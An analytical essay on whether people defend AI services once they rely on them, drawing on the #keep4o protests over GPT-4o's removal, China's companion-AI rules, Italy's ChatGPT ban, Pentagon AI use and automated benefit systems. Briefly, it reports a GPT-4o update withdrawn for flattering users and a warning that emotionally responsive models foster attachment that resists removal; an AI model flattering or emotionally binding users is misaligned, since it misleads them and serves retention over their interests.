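Defenders of a public program can often slow a cut, but a company can withdraw its AI service overnight. On August 7, 2025, the American company OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one of the AI models that wrote replies in its chatbot, ChatGPT. After strong protests from customers, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for those who paid, but removed it again six months later.

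Policy feedback theory is about public policies, but the idea of a constituency applies to commercial services too. Users form a constituency if they share a loss, know who caused it, organize, and influence the decision to withdraw the service.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that customers got no transition period. They also lost the menu for choosing a model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) explains that GPT-5 instead included a router, software that selects which of two models answers each question.

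| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Removed GPT-4o |
| August 8 | Promised to restore it for subscribers paying $20 a month |
| August 12 | Made it available to all paying customers and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal |
| Late September | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive conversations, whichever model the customer had chosen |
| January 29, 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT |
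| February 13, 2026 | Removed it for good |

After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, customers canceled subscriptions and signed petitions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI brings back fan favorite GPT-4o after a massive user revolt*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep the old model. OpenAI (2026) explained in January that some paying customers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. By then, it said, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day.

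OpenAI did not publish a headcount. The figure of 800,000 people in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* appears to be 0.1 percent of an assumed 800 million users. That percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among the paying users who could still choose it. If 5 percent of users paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users. The count was also daily, so it would miss a customer who used GPT-4o once a week on the other six days.

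### What the protesters said they had lost

Two studies examined posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read them all. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One user, who had named the companion, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui." Another 13 percent described relying on GPT-4o as a tool, mostly for work.

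Attachment and reliance have different political consequences. People who rely on a tool have little reason to protest once a substitute does the job equally well, but those attached to a companion may reject even a better model because it is a different one. The two often overlap. Of the 192 posts that described reliance, 93 also expressed attachment, including some by people who thought of the model as a colleague.

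Lai also found that the way OpenAI made the change may have affected the protest. Of the 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed," 16 (52 percent) demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with 15 percent of other posts. These numbers are small, and an angry writer may use both kinds of language without one leading to the other.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered the whole campaign, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these posts, 27,560 contained an explicit demand, and some contained several.

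| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain and take responsibility for its decisions | 46% |
| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop switching models or altering their behavior | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Recognize the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |

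Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust or a relationship. Only 11 percent cited personalized help with work, study and daily life, or a history of working together. This agrees with Lai's finding that attachment was more common than reliance. But both studies describe people who joined a public campaign. Customers who used GPT-4o for work may have complained privately or switched.

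Wu's percentages are also provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, sorted the posts. So far Wu has reported only a partial check on the reasons, in which one person read 200 posts, and no comparable check on the demands. The average account posted almost ten times, so a few very active people could have shaped the results.

### Why the second removal succeeded

Posting peaked around the final removal in February 2026, but OpenAI did not back down. The number of posts therefore cannot explain why the protest had worked in August.

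OpenAI had far less to lose when it withdrew GPT-4o a second time. The first withdrawal, in August 2025, removed ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, and most people used other models for the next six months. Newer models gained settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which OpenAI says it developed in response to the complaints, and customers had two weeks' notice of the second withdrawal. These decisions divided and compensated users much as Reagan and Thatcher had divided and compensated the recipients of public programs, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

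Shortly before the final removal, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that a few committed users were trying to replace the model themselves. Most campaigners wanted OpenAI to change its decision. Other companies' models were available, but only 2 percent of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives.

The service's design may have contributed to users' resistance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Users' attachment benefits a company but makes it harder to retire the product. But users can also have sound reasons to prefer an older model, so their attachment alone does not show that the model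 manipulated them.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

In China, government rules led companies to withdraw AI companions. The rules, which five agencies issued in April 2026, took effect on July 15 and cover services that imitate a human personality and sustain an emotional relationship with the user. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, providers may not induce emotional dependence and must remind users to take a break after two hours. They may not offer virtual partners to minors. Work assistants and question-answering tools are exempt unless they involve a sustained emotional relationship.

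The rules did not ban companions for adults, but the largest companies closed the features that let users create their own characters. Tencent did so on June 30, and ByteDance and Alibaba followed on July 15. Users of ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had created more than 8 million characters by 2024. Some people had made several, and many characters may not have been companions, so the number of people who lost a companion is unknown.

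People described losses as personal as those in the #keep4o campaign. In *‘I still miss him’*, a 24-year-old woman told Fu (2026) that she had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. Some users deleted the apps in protest or copied their chat histories to other services. Others urged people to phone the authorities and the companies. Some parents, however, were relieved that their children could no longer use the companions.

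Users disagreed about who was to blame. NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken* reports that users directed much of their anger at the companies for going further than the rules required. The founder of another Chinese technology company said the companies were dropping a feature that carried high risks and earned little. Other people suspected that the government wanted women to have real relationships and more children. Blaming a company may be safer in China than blaming the state, so public complaints may understate anger at the government.

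ByteDance gave Doubao users until October 15 to move their characters to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), one woman said she had joined a "rights-protection group," transferred her character and paid for another copy elsewhere, but neither copy felt the same. Even an imperfect substitute can weaken a protest, because people put their effort into saving what they can.

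The exemption for work tools also kept the number of protesters down. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and they could keep using its general assistant, so people who relied on it for work but had no companion lost nothing.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. ChatGPT was less than five months old, but some Italian software developers already called it an essential part of their daily routine.

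Many people apparently looked for a way around the ban. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. They estimated that searches on the first working day of the ban were 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than they would otherwise have been. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent that week. These figures do not show how many people reached ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that searches for virtual private networks returned to normal once the ban ended.

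There are conflicting estimates of how much developers' work suffered without ChatGPT. In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that output had fallen by about 50 percent over two working days, but they were measuring software releases, which only about 2.4 percent of the developers in their sample made on a typical day. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change. They have since replaced that paper with a study of more than 36,000 developers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no overall effect on experienced developers, though this group completed slightly fewer routine tasks. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code*, by contrast, estimates that productivity fell by 8.7 percent in the first week.

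Any shared loss was therefore small or brief, at least among developers, who could also still use GitHub Copilot, a specialized coding assistant, during the ban. The people who needed ChatGPT most were probably the most willing to set up a VPN, and once they regained access, they had less reason to campaign for everyone else.

### Resisting companies and governments

| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | China, 2026 | Italy, 2023 |
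|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Wide, and deep for some | Deep, for a small minority | Deep, for companion users | Small or brief |
| Known cause | OpenAI | OpenAI | Disputed | The data protection authority |
| Organization | Hashtag, petitions, cancellations | An established campaign | Calls to officials and companies, small groups | Scattered complaints |
| Influence on the decision | Partial reversal within a week | None apparent | No reversal by early September | None apparent |

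Only the users who protested in August 2025 had all the features of a constituency, and even they won nothing for customers who did not pay. Some of the users whose protests failed were at least as upset, but they had less leverage. OpenAI could restore a model without any change in the law, and it stood to lose $20 a month or more from each subscriber who left. Doubao's companions had been largely free, so most of their users had no payments to withhold. Users had no such leverage over regulators either, because a regulator loses no revenue when people leave a service.

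The four episodes do not prove that companies yield to users more easily than governments do, because the services and political systems also differed. OpenAI also did not yield in February. A fairer test would compare users of the same service in two countries, one where the company withdrew it and one where the government did.

### Keeping a service and letting AI decide more

People who protest when a company removes an AI service want back what they had, which is at most self-reinforcing feedback. They don't necessarily want AI to decide more. Accelerating feedback would require them to want more than they had before, and none of these studies measured whether they did.

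*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes customers' objections to software that chose a model for them, a choice they had previously made themselves. This was a small case of delegation to AI, and the reaction suggests that some users wanted AI to decide less. Part of the anger may have come from a fault, since Altman said the router had broken for part of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber." But users still demanded control over the choice of model in posts over the following months.

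People who object to OpenAI's router choosing their model may still let a chatbot make other decisions, for example by asking GPT-4o whether to leave a job. Wu had no category for posts in favor of letting AI make more decisions, so the study cannot rule them out. Some may have been counted under rights and welfare, a category that combines claims about people with claims about AI.

Attachment and reliance could each lead people to delegate to AI in their private lives. They may follow a companion's advice because they trust it, or hand over a task because they have lost the habit of doing it. They can do either without believing that AI should have more authority over others, so someone could campaign to get an AI companion back and still want a person to decide her insurance claim.

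## Whether reliance on AI builds support for more delegation

People who protest to get a chatbot back, as GPT-4o's users did in 2025, are defending a service they already had. Reliance on AI would build support for more delegation only if it also made people want AI to do or decide more. The argument that it will do so has five steps:

1. Reliance makes it costly to go back to working without AI.
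2. The people who would bear that cost notice it.
3. They organize.
4. They ask for more delegation, and not just for the current service to continue.
5. Officials respond.

Companies and government agencies can hand more work to AI without public demand, so delegation may grow even if relying on AI does not build support for it.

### Governments and economies that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people to function. A government needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices, and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Companies need employees and customers with wages to spend. If AI takes over this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, even if they can still vote.

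Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending supply $80 of every $100 a government collects. A protest that stops a quarter of that income costs the government $20. If taxes on AI companies' profits replaced most of this revenue, so that people supplied only $20 of every $100, the same protest would cost $5. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state," which lives on oil or similar income and so has less need to satisfy its citizens. But oil wealth has not made Norway undemocratic, probably because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry.

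Their argument doesn't require voters to support delegation, though public support would make delegation harder to reverse. They expect competition to drive it, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. Companies that profit from AI also have a reason to resist regulation and to spend money on changing policy and public opinion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption.

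### What it would cost to go back

AI use is already widespread. In a survey reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 67 percent of Americans said they had used AI at least a few times in the previous month. Roughly a fifth of American firms used it in 2026, according to Census Bureau surveys. Federal agencies listed about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70 percent more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Those figures exclude the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Most of the listed uses were still pilots or plans, and agencies had already retired about 9 percent.

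These figures don't measure how much anyone would miss the AI. For an employer, that depends on what it did with the time AI saved. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that more than 95,000 people at the Department of Veterans Affairs use its internal chatbot, and that users say it saves them two to three hours a week. At two hours each, that is 190,000 hours a week, or the working time of 4,750 full-time employees. If the department has kept all its staff, losing the chatbot would make their weeks busier, but if it has let 4,750 people go, it would have to hire and train replacements. Federal agencies have lost many employees since early 2025, and FedTech describes AI as helping to fill the gaps, so giving up AI may already be expensive for some agencies.

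The best evidence of how hard it is to remove an AI system comes from the Defense Department. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude AI models, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some users stalled, hoping the dispute would end, and that some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. One contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

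The department missed its August deadline to stop using Claude. People familiar with its work told the BBC that it was still using Claude for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The department stopped that fall, after an appeals court upheld Hegseth's decision, MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. By then it had signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

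The Pentagon therefore showed that it could leave a supplier within a year, at some cost, but it never tried to stop using AI. Other agencies are preparing to change suppliers more easily. The FBI's head of AI said the bureau builds its systems so that it can "plug and play" different models, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). This reduces the bureau's dependence on any one supplier but could increase its dependence on AI in general, because a dispute with one company would no longer interrupt the work.

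### Loss of skill

Going back is also harder if people have lost the skill to do the work themselves. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They looked only at examinations the doctors did without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. The study had no control group, and differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the drop.

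A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through more than 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
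|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the beginning. But these doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error around the final rate runs from about 23 to 31 percent, so the trial can't rule out a drop of 5 points, almost as large as the one in Poland.

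### What people notice

A doctor whose detection rate has fallen does not see the growths she misses, so she may need the AI more than she did a year earlier without knowing it. Much of the government's use of AI is also hidden from the people it affects. For example, the tax agency uses AI to choose which returns to audit, and a taxpayer whose return is not chosen cannot tell whether software or a person made the decision.

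Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports a January poll of registered voters in which 53 percent said AI had not made much difference to their lives, 26 percent said it had helped them and 20 percent said it had harmed them. Voters under 30 were more positive, with 45 percent reporting help and 28 percent harm. Some of those who reported little difference may well be right, such as people who use a chatbot twice a week. Others may rely on AI inside products they don't think of as AI.

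People notice the costs of AI more easily than the benefits, because some of the costs appear on household bills. Many Americans blame data centers, the large buildings of computers that run AI and other internet services, for rising electricity bills. Similarly, the surtax that turned retirees against the Medicare expansion of 1988 was easier to notice than the benefits it paid for.

### Who organizes

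So far, the people who have organized most effectively in favor of AI are those who sell it or invest in it. Two political networks that AI money helped to fund spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections, on opposite sides of the argument over regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results, with two races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
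|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers | Investors including Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success came that June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. The spending may have frightened other legislators, but it also provoked a reaction. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation amid strong objections from OpenAI employees. In July, employees of AI companies publicly called for the industry to pace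 development.

AI companies are thus a divided constituency, but neither side is campaigning for people to use less AI. Anthropic can want stricter safety rules and still want to sell Claude widely. Some companies have also asked for national rules, which could either set tougher standards or let companies escape the states' standards. Leading the Future wants one federal framework to replace what it sees as a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

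Organized public opposition to AI has mainly targeted data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), which counted slightly fewer measures, reports that citizens initiated more than half of them and that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development. An opposition group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

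Opposition to data centers had been growing for some time. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion over most of the previous year. The figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company. Construction was also booming, so there were more projects to oppose.

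These votes are weaker evidence about delegation than they look. Many of the measures apply only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of power demand, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. Residents worried about electricity, water, noise and having no say. Someone can ask a chatbot for advice every day and still vote against a data center next door, just as many drivers fought freeways through their own neighborhoods. Early market commentary also suggests that existing data centers become more valuable when new ones are hard to build, so their owners could come to defend the restrictions.

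### Whether users want AI to decide more

In a September 2026 poll, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a government priority. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, partly because they expect medical advances and fear falling behind China.

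If reliance on AI built support for delegation, frequent users should differ from everyone else. They are more hopeful about AI, but almost as likely to want more regulation of it. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 40 percent of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious and 26 percent were more anxious, compared with 11 percent and 58 percent of people who rarely or never used AI. Using AI may have made people hopeful, or hopeful people may have been more willing to try it. Among frequent users, 62 percent wanted more regulation, compared with 66 percent of the public. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57 percent wanted more.

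People who want AI regulated may not want less of it, though. Passengers want strict rules for airlines and fly more because of them. A user who would gladly let AI handle her taxes may also want a law that makes the AI's supplier pay for mistakes. The polls are evidence against the idea that users will demand freedom for AI companies, but they don't measure how many decisions users want AI to make.

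Support for more regulation of AI in the United States rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, while AI use was spreading. This may be a thermostatic response, with people wanting more restraint as AI does more, or a reaction to AI-enabled hacking, electricity prices or election-year publicity. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people generally preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. Those who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it.

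The clearest requests for more delegation have come from officials who already use AI. At the agency that runs Medicare, about 500 fraud investigators face 4 million to 5 million claims a day, roughly 9,000 each. At one minute per claim, an investigator could review about 5 percent of her share in an eight-hour day. About 250 AI models now flag suspicious claims. Jeneen Iwugo, who runs the antifraud center, told a conference that "the longer leash I get, the more I'm able to push the needle." The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also began with such a request. The department had been using Claude under limits and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

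Both cases look like accelerating feedback inside government, but they could have other explanations. The Trump administration favored wider use of AI from the start, and an official who speaks at a technology conference is likely to be an enthusiast. Agencies that tried AI and lost interest get less attention, though some of the retired projects in the federal inventory are presumably theirs.

### How officials respond

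Officials hear from organized companies that want fewer AI rules and from a public that mostly wants more. Neither has won outright. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Senate procedure protects AI companies from new federal rules much as it protects a permanent benefit from repeal, because companies don't need a new law to keep selling AI. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. That threshold doesn't block state laws, and the industry would need a federal law to override them, which would also take 60 Senate votes.

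The midterms encouraged politicians who wanted more regulation. Two state legislators who had written AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won seats in Congress. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then endorsed state AI rules. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several Democrats who won after campaigning against data centers or the AI industry. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so these candidates might have won on other issues.

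In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. That figure probably overstates the issue's importance, because people asked about a single issue tend to say it matters. When Navigator Research asked people in October to choose five priorities from a list, 21 percent included AI, up from 7 percent in December 2025 but far below the 61 percent who included the cost of living.

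None of this has kept agencies from adopting more AI. They can do so under existing law, usually without a vote, and voters seldom hear about it. If the public pays attention to data centers but not to claims software, it may slow construction without affecting how much the government delegates to AI.

### Two automated systems that governments gave up

Australia and the Netherlands each automated part of their benefit systems and later had to stop. Australia's system, known as Robodebt, applied a fixed rule, and the Dutch one used a statistical model to choose which applications to check, so neither used anything like today's AI.

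From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the government with their tax records. The tax records gave annual income, but benefits depended on income in each two-week period, so the system often divided the year's income by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, or A$26,000, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every two-week period, including those for which she had correctly reported no income. The government sent her a bill and left her to prove that she didn't owe the money.

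The system soon sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year. In November 2019 the government conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million. The system had no popular constituency, because recipients wanted it gone and taxpayers as a group had little reason to fight for it. Even so, every payment it collected made stopping more expensive, because admitting the mistake meant giving the money back.

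The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. From 2013 it scored applications for risk using a model trained on earlier cases, with foreign nationality treated as a warning sign. The model was only part of the cause, because officials made the accusations and harsh rules made the consequences ruinous for parents. Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

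Voters played a small part in both reversals. The Australian coalition that ran Robodebt won reelection in May 2019, six months before it conceded in court. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, led his party to first place in an election two months after his cabinet resigned. The self-undermining feedback worked through courts, the press and parliament because the people harmed were too few and too isolated to decide an election.

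These systems took money from people, so they aren't evidence of whether people will defend automation that helps them. Veterans are a better test. The Department of Veterans Affairs says software helped cut the average wait for a decision on a claim from 141 days to 81. If the department switched it off and waits grew again, veterans' organizations would protest. But they would be defending quick decisions rather than the software, and might be just as happy if the department hired more staff. A representative of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told Congress in April 2026 that quality should count for more than speed. The department reported that it had decided 94 percent of individual issues correctly, but only 83 percent of whole claims. A claim with three issues, each 94 percent likely to be right, would be entirely correct about 83 percent of the time (0.94³).

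### How AI services differ from public benefits

People who depend on a public pension can't get it anywhere else, but someone who loses a chatbot can usually open another the same day. Users are therefore less likely to fight for a particular product unless they have grown attached to it, and a company that loses a political fight can't count on its customers to rescue it. A ban on all chatbots would leave users without an alternative. Users who have never acted together might then discover a common interest, as people with health insurance did when Congress threatened to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017.

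The law entitles a retiree to a pension of a definite amount, so she can tell when a government cuts it. A chatbot customer has no such entitlement. The company can raise the price, lower usage limits or substitute a cheaper model, and the customer may not be able to say what she has lost. Governments could change this by promising people AI services, such as a free AI tutor for every pupil. This would be a public benefit, and parents might defend it as one.

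Most users also gain too little from AI to get involved in politics over it. If AI saves 100 million people an hour a week each, the total benefit is large, but few of them will attend a hearing to protect their share. A supplier that earns $10 a month from each of them takes in $12 billion a year and can afford a permanent staff of lobbyists. This makes AI more like highways than pensions, since construction companies and state agencies defended road spending on behalf of drivers who rarely had to think about it. But highways also created physical lock-in, and AI has not yet rearranged daily life to that extent, although offices that have replaced staff with software are moving in that direction.

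### What would count as evidence

Suppose a benefits office lets AI decide 20 percent of its cases, with a right of appeal to a person, and the people it serves think that share is about right. The office then raises the share to 40 percent. A few years later, researchers ask the same people what share they would prefer.

| Preferred share afterward | What it would show | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
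| 10% | Self-undermining feedback | Support a cut to below the original level |
| 20% | A thermostatic response only | Ask the office to return to the original level |
| 40% | Self-reinforcing feedback | Oppose both a cut and an increase |
| 50% | Accelerating feedback | Ask the office to automate more decisions |

An answer of 30 percent would mean that people had partly adapted, with a λ of 0.5 in the adaptation formula. To rule out a general change in attitudes to AI, researchers would need to compare these people with similar people at an office that stayed at 20 percent. Ideally, the government would choose at random which offices expanded first, as Mexico did with the villages in its cash transfer program. Researchers would also have to check that people knew AI was deciding their cases, because people can't come to like a change they haven't noticed.

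Behavior would be more convincing evidence of accelerating feedback than survey answers. If feedback is accelerating, people who can choose between a human decision and an AI decision should choose AI more often, and for more serious matters, as they gain experience with it. They should also support candidates or organizations that promise to extend the choice to others. A rise in AI use alone would not show that feedback is accelerating, since people may use an automated system because the office has closed its telephone line.

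Researchers could run the same test on officials. When an agency's AI contract ends, they could record whether its staff ask for the same system, a broader one or none, and whether agencies that lost more employees ask for more AI. If requests for AI follow staff cuts, the agency may be making up for a shortage of people rather than responding to good experience with AI. Researchers couldn't tell these two explanations apart from an inventory of AI uses, but an agency that was only short of people should ask for less AI once it could hire again.
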